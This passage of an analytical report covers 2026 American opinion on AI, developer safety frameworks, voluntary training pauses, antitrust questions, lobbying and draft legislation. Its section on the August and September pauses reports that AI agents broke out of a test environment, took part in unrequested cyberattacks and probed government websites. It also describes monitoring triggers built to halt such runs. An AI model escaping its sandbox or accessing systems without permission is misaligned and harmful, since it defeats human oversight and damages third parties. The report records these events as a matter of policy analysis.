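In September 2026, employees of AI companies warned publicly about existential risk, and some company leaders called for a slowdown. At the end of that month, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

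That figure is about the same as before September. In January, 60% of registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. The figure for all adults was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in a May YouGov poll (2026).

The answer options also affect the comparison. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. If Pew's figure counted only people with an opinion, it would be 75%, and AP-NORC's later result would look like a fall. A modest rise or fall is therefore possible, though a very large one would probably have shown up in these polls.

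| Measure | Before September 2026 | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 60% (January), 63% (February), 71% (May) | 64% |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 55% (March) | 53% |

The second row is the better comparison, because Quinnipiac asked the same question both times. The two-point difference is well within sampling error.

However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes concern as rising fast in a poll taken on September 18–21. Both findings may be right, since someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals could become much more worried about rogue AI agents without changing their view of AI in daily life.

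The September polls don't show that the public went from uneasy to alarmed, because they measure opinion rather than action, and some of that opinion hardly changed. The best measure of how highly voters rank AI is still from the start of June, when 6% put it among their top two issues. That poll came before the warnings, so it can't show how they affected AI's importance to voters, but most voters at the November midterms still put other issues first. A small group of very active people could also frighten politicians without showing up in a national poll.

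### The parties are moving apart

Many Democrats and many Republicans are concerned about AI, but the gap between the parties has grown. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. At about the same time, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%.

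| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Different pollsters and questions explain some of this, but the gap in both September polls is more than three times as large as in either of the earlier ones. President Trump had argued against slowing AI development, citing competition with China. Republicans may have followed him, or Democrats may have reacted against him. Polls alone can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could if it showed some randomly chosen people Trump's position before asking for their own.

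A partisan divide would make AI a better fit for the thermostat model, which works best for issues that split the parties. It could also end the quiet bipartisan bargaining that supporters of moderate concern are counting on. So far, the parties agree on the basic aims. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. They differed more over the environment and competition with other countries.

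Age differences may be changing too. In Fox News' January poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September the younger group was more concerned. Worry about jobs is a likely reason. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic.

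### Few people trust anyone to handle AI

Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. This is a problem for the claim because it relies on developers' caution, which can't reassure voters who don't believe in it.

Distrust also makes it harder for companies to forestall regulation through voluntary restraint, because people who doubt that restraint have more reason to organize for a law. Americans don't believe the companies, but few have organized, probably because AI isn't a high enough priority for them. If they came to care more about it, a voluntary safety framework might do little to reassure them.

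But people can distrust company leaders and still believe their warnings. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, as some AI leaders have said. People may believe such a warning because it seems to go against the company's interests, or they may have reached the same view from films, news or their own experience. Researchers could test these explanations by attributing the same warning to an executive, a former employee or a university scientist, and showing each version to a random group.

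Trust in government is not much higher. In Fox News' January poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that had hardly changed since 2023. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Trump's handling of AI had 31% approval and 67% disapproval. This distrust may help explain support for independent safety standards, since "independent" suggests that someone other than the companies or politicians would set them.

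### Unease is not worldwide

People in most countries feel more positive about AI than Americans do. Gallup found that in 34 of 37 countries, more adults felt positive about it than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The more fearful countries tended to be wealthy ones with many daily users (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*), a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

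These differences matter because developers compete across borders. If voters in one country want a slowdown and voters in another are enthusiastic, the first country's government may worry about falling behind. AP-NORC's respondents were less worried about this than their president was, with slightly fewer than half saying that competing with China should be a highly important goal.

People can like a technology and still want strict rules for it, so Europeans can't be described simply as more or less frightened of AI than Americans. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, and 84% said that AI needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency in workplace decisions.

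### What AI researchers worry about

The claim also depends on how worried developers are. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent survey of AI researchers. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses, all from June and July 2024. They compared these responses with 2023 surveys of the British public.

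Researchers were far more optimistic than the British public about AI's benefits. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did not expect any.

The two groups agreed more closely about harms. When asked to pick from a list, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime in the top three. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down what worried them most. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of aligning AI with human values and keeping control of it.

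O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a sign that extinction gets too much attention, but the figure measures whether researchers prioritize the risk, not how likely they think it is. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction could still write "misinformation" because it is already happening. The Argument's poll showed a similar gap between belief and priority among voters.

The survey is weak evidence about staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. The other 23%, fewer than 1,000 people, included government employees and staff of every kind of company. Only 4.3% of those invited were in the final sample, and those who replied may have had unusually strong views. The answers also predate two years of rapid progress.

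Working for a company seems to affect researchers' views. Those at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They may know more about the systems, or have a financial reason to play down the danger. Staff at the few companies that train the most capable models may differ again, because some joined out of concern about catastrophe. Even an accurate survey of their views would not show whether a developer is risk-aware in this report's sense, which also requires the developer to give something up.

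### Which messages move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people online. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four random messages.

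This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every message important. If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as the best 35 times and the worst 15 times, its score is 35 − 15 = 20. A message that people pick equally often as best and worst scores zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

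These scores are relative, so they don't measure how many people a message would persuade. Some of the 18 messages would score above zero and others below it whether all of them were very persuasive or none persuaded anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that saw no message, and they did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. One odd message about AI as a therapist pulled the average for the mental-health theme below zero, and without it the average was zero. Several of the researchers work for organizations that run or support public campaigns, so they have an interest in finding messages that work.

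Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction warnings fail, though they admit they have no direct evidence that these apply to AI: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their lives. If the third reason is right, a serious AI accident might quickly make extinction warnings more effective by giving people a familiar example. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the 1983 film *The Day After* worked on American audiences partly because people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

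Internet searches fit this explanation. Global searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when leading scientists signed a statement about it in May 2023, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. Search data are a useful supplement to opinion polls because searching is at least a small action, but the figures are volatile and people may look up a subject without wanting anything done about it.

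### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then measured their concerns.

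In a survey experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. Because participants were randomly assigned to the headlines, the experiment gives good evidence that the headlines caused the change, which an ordinary poll can't provide.

The result is consistent with the message test, because a warning about extinction can increase concern without being a good way to get people to contact a politician. But reading headlines in an experiment is unlike seeing months of news coverage, and the effect may fade within days. The experiments also can't show whether extinction displaces other subjects in a legislature, where time is much more limited than a person's capacity to worry.

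If people are moved by worries about jobs and children, public pressure will probably start there, and the resulting rules may do little about engineered pandemics or loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They accept that the response might instead stop at parental controls and content warnings. Those measures would satisfy many worried voters without reducing the largest risks.

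### Why 70% support can produce no law

Politicians respond to how many votes an issue will change, which polls of support don't measure. Suppose 70% of voters in a district favor a law on AI testing and 20% oppose it. The law would change the votes of 2% of supporters and 10% of opponents, who include people whose jobs or investments depend on AI. A legislator who backs the law then gains 1.4% of the electorate (0.70 × 2%) and loses 2% (0.20 × 10%), so voting against it is safer even though most of the district wants it.

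Campaign money can widen the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the industry's allies have set up political committees to help elect candidates likely to avoid regulating AI. They argue that when an issue has low salience, officials and organized interests decide it with little influence from the public.

People also agree less about specific bills than about regulation in general. The 47% who want AI companies to slow down and the 30% who want them to stop until someone has evaluated their systems would all tell a pollster that they favor more regulation, but a single bill may disappoint one of these groups. Voters who expect the government to regulate badly may want rules in principle but have no desire to campaign for the rules proposed. Neither party has a clear lead in trust on AI, so neither can expect much reward for passing a bill.

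Many people who worry about AI don't think they can influence it. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Trippenbach and colleagues heard something similar in focus groups, where people cared deeply about losing work to AI but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

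A change in salience could alter a legislator's choice even if overall support stayed the same. In the example, if the share of supporters who would change their vote rose from 2% to 5% while the poll still showed 70% support, a legislator who backed the law would gain 3.5% of the electorate and still lose only 2%.

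## How developers have behaved

Few voters choose candidates because of AI, so much of the restraint so far has come from developers. Their awareness of risk restrains them only if they slow down even when that means losing money, customers or a lead over rivals. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to do that.

### What would make a company stop

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published conditions for holding back a model. All three have left themselves some room to relax those conditions if competitors are less careful.

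| Framework | What triggers a halt | Who decides | How competitors matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the High threshold, which delays its release, or the Critical one, which also halts its development | Company leaders, with board oversight | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe and believe Anthropic is ahead of its rivals | Company leaders, with board oversight | The promise to delay applies only if Anthropic is in the lead |
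| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model that reaches a "critical capability level" can't go on general release until the company accepts the case that it is safe | Internal governance bodies | Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards lose much of their value unless other developers adopt them |

OpenAI's clause about competitors is the most detailed. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must confirm that the danger has changed, announce that it is doing so, and judge that the move won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI made an announcement but have little means of checking its judgment about risk.

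Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever other companies did. Under the 2026 version of its policy, it would have no written duty to stop if it considered its own model dangerous but was in second place.

Such clauses make a careful developer's safeguards depend on those of careless rivals. Suppose a careful company requires safeguards worth 8 on a ten-point scale, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. A clause like OpenAI's would let the careful company drop to 4. This could happen fairly easily, since the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to three of the nine developers it assessed in mid-2026. But a developer with a low grade would have this effect only if its models were capable enough to be as dangerous as the careful company's.

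Frameworks can also target the wrong risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted this about his own company's policy in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a company with a fixed list of requirements may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said older frameworks dealt mainly with releasing finished models and not with what happens during development. OpenAI now also writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly.

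### The pauses of August and September

In tests during 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents did so after breaking out of a closed test environment, and Anthropic's did so partly because a test had internet access by mistake.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's two-week halt, announced on August 18, was the first time the company had paused development over safety. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued.

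Forlini reports that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, while Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* says only that OpenAI couldn't rule it out. Either way, a written threshold seems to have contributed to a pause. But OpenAI said at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The new version could cover more of the development process, as Altman's criticism suggests it should, or it could make another pause less likely.

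OpenAI also added a much faster trigger. New monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. If the tools detect the problem, this could stop a dangerous run in about an hour without a decision by senior executives.

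Anthropic disclosed its own pause on September 1. It had suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased Claude models and, more briefly, its in-house tests. It had also stopped training those models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

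Two and a half weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By then it had probably already paused some training. That pause was consistent with the statement, because it applied to certain training environments rather than a whole model, but the public could not have known about it. Restraint can forestall a law only if people can see it, so the pause is hard to explain as an attempt to head off regulation during the weeks before Anthropic disclosed it.

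Employees may have had more influence than voters. After the incidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so a few hundred worried employees can put pressure on a developer in ways that millions of mildly worried voters don't.

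### How much the pauses slowed development

The main voluntary brakes of 2026 lasted weeks rather than months, and each company kept working on many other things.

| Brake | Length | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt of some training | Two weeks | Smaller runs, evaluations and product work continued |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning runs | No end date when announced | Same as above |
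| Anthropic's halt of higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1 |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Safety and security work continued |

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, at most 24 days after announcing its pause, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A short delay can be enough if engineers fix the problem quickly, as former OpenAI board member Helen Toner suggested when she argued that pacing means taking "enough time" rather than a fixed amount. But 24 days gave outsiders very little time to check the work. The US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

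OpenAI's new safeguards may slow it more than its two-week pause did. The company expects them to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. On the same hardware, ten weeks of affected training would take twelve, so two such runs would add four weeks. OpenAI could avoid the delay by paying for more chips.

The pauses took money and staff time, though it is difficult to say how much. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing, a small amount for a company preparing a trillion-dollar stock listing. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. The transfers began in April, before the incidents became public, so they are better evidence of planned caution than of a reaction to bad publicity.

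Developers could also have commercial reasons to slow down. By September, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power loses less by delaying a training run, because it can use the same chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that such a shortage caused the August pause, which came before Astra's launch, but it could make slowing down less expensive in the future.

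Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the changes "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and said serious controls to prevent such incidents still seemed to be missing. OpenAI later paused after its agents probed government websites, which showed that the company was still willing to stop. But the August safeguards had not prevented another serious incident, which supports Adler's concern about missing controls.

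### Amodei's plan and Altman's reply

On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in the incident at OpenAI, many agents had worked together on cyberattacks that nobody had requested. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

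Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom argues for a late pause for much the same reason.

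Altman had already discussed a coordinated pause with his staff. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he supported Amodei within hours and promised to match his commitment on evaluators. Two days later, Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, or for an exemption from antitrust law. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that he accepted the change would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. Like Amodei, he said pacing did not mean stopping.

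Amodei made his plan more specific on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for a law, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains in more detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and not only before release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both their release and their training.
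- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Models above certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Two of these principles go well beyond his position in June, when he compared AI regulation to the Federal Aviation Administration's control of aircraft and emphasized testing models and blocking their release. By November he also wanted regulation to include the power to stop training and a limit on how quickly AI could improve AI. He opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm and said that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

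Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

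After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable, while Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about how small the offer is relative to the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

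Häggström assumes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to 12 to 18 months. Only the longer total comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei considered valuable.

Even these totals are too high, because research can continue with the previous model during each wait. If a new model would double the speed of research, 14 days with the old one would produce as much progress as seven days with the new one. Each wait would then delay research by only a week, and six waits would delay it by six weeks. Amodei fairly describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step.

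### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

In the race model, a developer that slows down alone might lose its lead, so it might want its rivals to slow down at the same time. Developers could try to agree on this, but American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly could violate it, much as they would by agreeing to produce less. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that the society couldn't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

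The law leaves developers some ways to cooperate. Each company can decide on its own to pause, even if it expects others to follow. Companies can also campaign together for a law that would slow all of them, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying. Agreements on safety standards are often legal too, depending on how they affect competition. A private agreement on speed is the hardest to make legally, and under the race model it appears to be what developers most need.

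Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, claiming that the companies had made such an agreement. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions, which the subscribers argue shows he knew the legal risk. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers treat these statements as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

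The subscribers want a court order and triple damages. Suppose a court found that slower progress had made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less. Each subscriber would have lost $12 over a year and could recover $36, so a class of ten million people could win $360 million. The subscribers may well lose, since publicly supporting an idea is not necessarily agreeing to carry it out. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives to say less in public, which would make voluntary restraint harder for voters to see.

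Some critics oppose giving the companies a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organize safety talks. Permission to discuss safety could also give competitors a chance to discuss prices or customers. Maxwell and colleagues' pollution model supports letting an industry coordinate its restraint, but it assumes that companies would use the permission for that purpose. A government could reduce the risk by attending the talks and limiting the permission to particular safety measures.

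### Investors and China

Stock listings could make restraint harder, because shareholders usually want growth. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, on the day it announced the delay to its next model. The company had listed less than two weeks earlier, in November, at $83 a share, and the price had fallen below that the week before the announcement.

One day's share price is weak evidence about the effect of a safety measure, especially for a newly listed company. Investors may have decided that the delay would prevent an expensive accident, or that it signaled confidence in the products Anthropic already had. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that investors may also not want companies to spend billions racing to build the biggest model. If shareholders reward caution, more companies can be cautious.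 But the price rise also makes the delay look less like a sacrifice. The harder test will come when Anthropic must choose between extending a delay and keeping customers who are leaving for a better model.

Chinese competition limits how long American companies can wait. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up about 23% of a six-month lead, or about 12% of a one-year lead. The year or two that Amodei wants for safety research would use up the entire lead, unless China also slowed down or the United States increased its lead.

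Amodei wants to slow China by other means. He supports tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, along with talks on safety. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from an agreement on how fast to develop AI. Export controls could make such an agreement harder to reach, since Chinese leaders have little reason to accept a pause that preserves an American lead.

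Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, publicly disagreed with the call to slow down. Nvidia makes money from larger training runs and wider exports, so he has a commercial reason to oppose much of Amodei's plan. But that doesn't refute his side's strongest argument, that a one-sided slowdown might only change who builds the most dangerous systems. The argument is weaker against short delays and security work. Protecting a model from theft may preserve the American lead, because a stolen model would let a competitor catch up immediately.

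### The leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have let evaluators work without a license and overridden some state rules. Safety advocates were furious. Anthropic promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

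Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic hoped would eventually become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a bill a company circulates shows what it is asking for and sets the starting point for later negotiations. If a developer's opening offer is weak, the final compromise will probably be weaker.

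Amodei replied on December 7 that he had not read the draft, that his staff should not have made it look like a complete bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He accepted responsibility for the mistakes but insisted that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public. A Chinese translation of his full reply is in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

The draft doesn't fit that claim very well. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that posed "unacceptable risks", a much lower bar than an imminent catastrophe. He also suggested that private evaluators should need government authorization and inspection. The draft seems weaker on both points. His failure to read it may explain the difference, but in that case Anthropic let a weaker proposal than its chief executive's reach Congress.

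Amodei argues that an agency may become more rigorous if it has to justify its decisions to a judge. An agency that can block any model it likes, he says, never has to develop a careful procedure and may end up approving models too easily. This is plausible, and judicial review could also stop officials from punishing companies for political reasons. But that doesn't explain why the government should have to prove an imminent catastrophe. A rule could let officials block a model first and then require them to defend the decision in court within a few days.

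Amodei also presents the draft as part of a longer record of supporting regulation. In 2024 he spent weeks working on amendments to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. He believed it could not become law unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and he says an investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose it. The governor vetoed the bill. Amodei says Anthropic later wanted a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, but the bill's sponsor had to make concessions so that another large developer would at least stay neutral.

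If Amodei's account is right, which laws pass may depend on the second most cautious large company rather than the most cautious one. Anthropic's support was not enough for SB 1047 to become law, and another company's reluctance weakened SB 53. But Amodei has an interest in describing these compromises as unavoidable. Some safety advocates blame Anthropic for accepting too little, and he says they demand too much and have made AI safety a partisan issue.

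### Election spending

Developers and their investors are also paying to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants lighter AI regulation and opposes separate rules in each state, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta has financed separate committees.

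Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Amodei says Anthropic funded opposition to Leading the Future as part of a wider effort to stop Congress from overriding state laws. Leading the Future had at least five times as much money as Anthropic had given to the other side, though these early figures don't cover spending in the last months before the midterms.

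The money may matter more because voters rank AI so low among their concerns. A committee can oppose a candidate over AI regulation without mentioning AI in its advertising. When Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, it attacked his previous work for the data company Palantir. Other politicians could conclude that regulating AI is risky, even if few voters disliked the law.

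The spending also makes it harder to judge OpenAI's awareness of risk. Brockman's donations are personal, and it is consistent to want one federal standard while opposing 50 state ones. But until a federal standard exists, defeating state laws leaves developers with fewer restrictions. A company's leaders can therefore support careful development in their own laboratories while helping to prevent rules that would bind their successors.

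### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many critics think developers warn about catastrophe because it helps their business. The blogger Rod Trent wrote after Amodei's September essay that "existential risk" was Anthropic's marketing department. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) says slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". These critics are accusing developers of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself instead of the public.

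Warnings could benefit a developer by making its products sound powerful, attracting researchers who care about safety, and leading to rules that keep out smaller rivals. A safety requirement that costs $50 million a year would take 0.5% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $500 million. A general slowdown might also preserve the current ranking of companies. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

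Amodei says he studied the economic theory behind regulatory capture and found that it mostly doesn't apply to AI in the way critics suggest. He also denies that AI has a public relations problem. He thinks people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that public concern after a company discloses them is democratic accountability working properly. His proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would escape most of the cost, but it could still burden a challenger about to catch up.

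He also argues that companies can use competition to spread good practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety measure, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the measure. Self-interest could make developers safer in this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate their interest in safety to get a job. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race by staying at the front, when it could set an example from second place.

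Sincerity and self-interest often lead to the same behavior, so many of the companies' actions are weak evidence of which is stronger. Suppose an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or purely self-interested. If a sincere company would announce a six-week delay 60% of the time and a self-interested one 40% of the time, the announcement should raise the observer's estimate of sincerity only from 50% to 60%. If a sincere company would take some much more expensive step 50% of the time and a self-interested one only 5% of the time, that step should raise the estimate from 50% to about 91%.

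The most informative evidence would come from choices where safety and profit clearly conflict. For example, a developer might keep a finished model off the market for months while a competitor sold a similar one, support a law that cost it more than it cost its rivals, or let outside evaluators publish findings it disliked. None of the 2026 pauses was as demanding as these choices would be.

Developers' private behavior also reveals more than their essays. Anthropic's unannounced pause counts somewhat in its favor, but the weak bill it circulated in confidence counts against it. The antitrust suit could produce better evidence, even though the subscribers don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. If it goes far enough, the companies may have to hand over internal messages about why they paused, what they expected the pause to cost, and whether they were watching their competitors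 when they decided to resume.

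## What laws the years of unease produced

The pauses of 2026 lasted only as long as the companies wanted. A law can bind a developer even after its leaders change their minds, so laws are a better test of whether cautious developers and an uneasy public produce useful limits. That combination roughly existed from 2023 to August 2026. In that time, California, New York and the European Union passed laws on the most capable models, while Congress passed none.

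### California's first attempt

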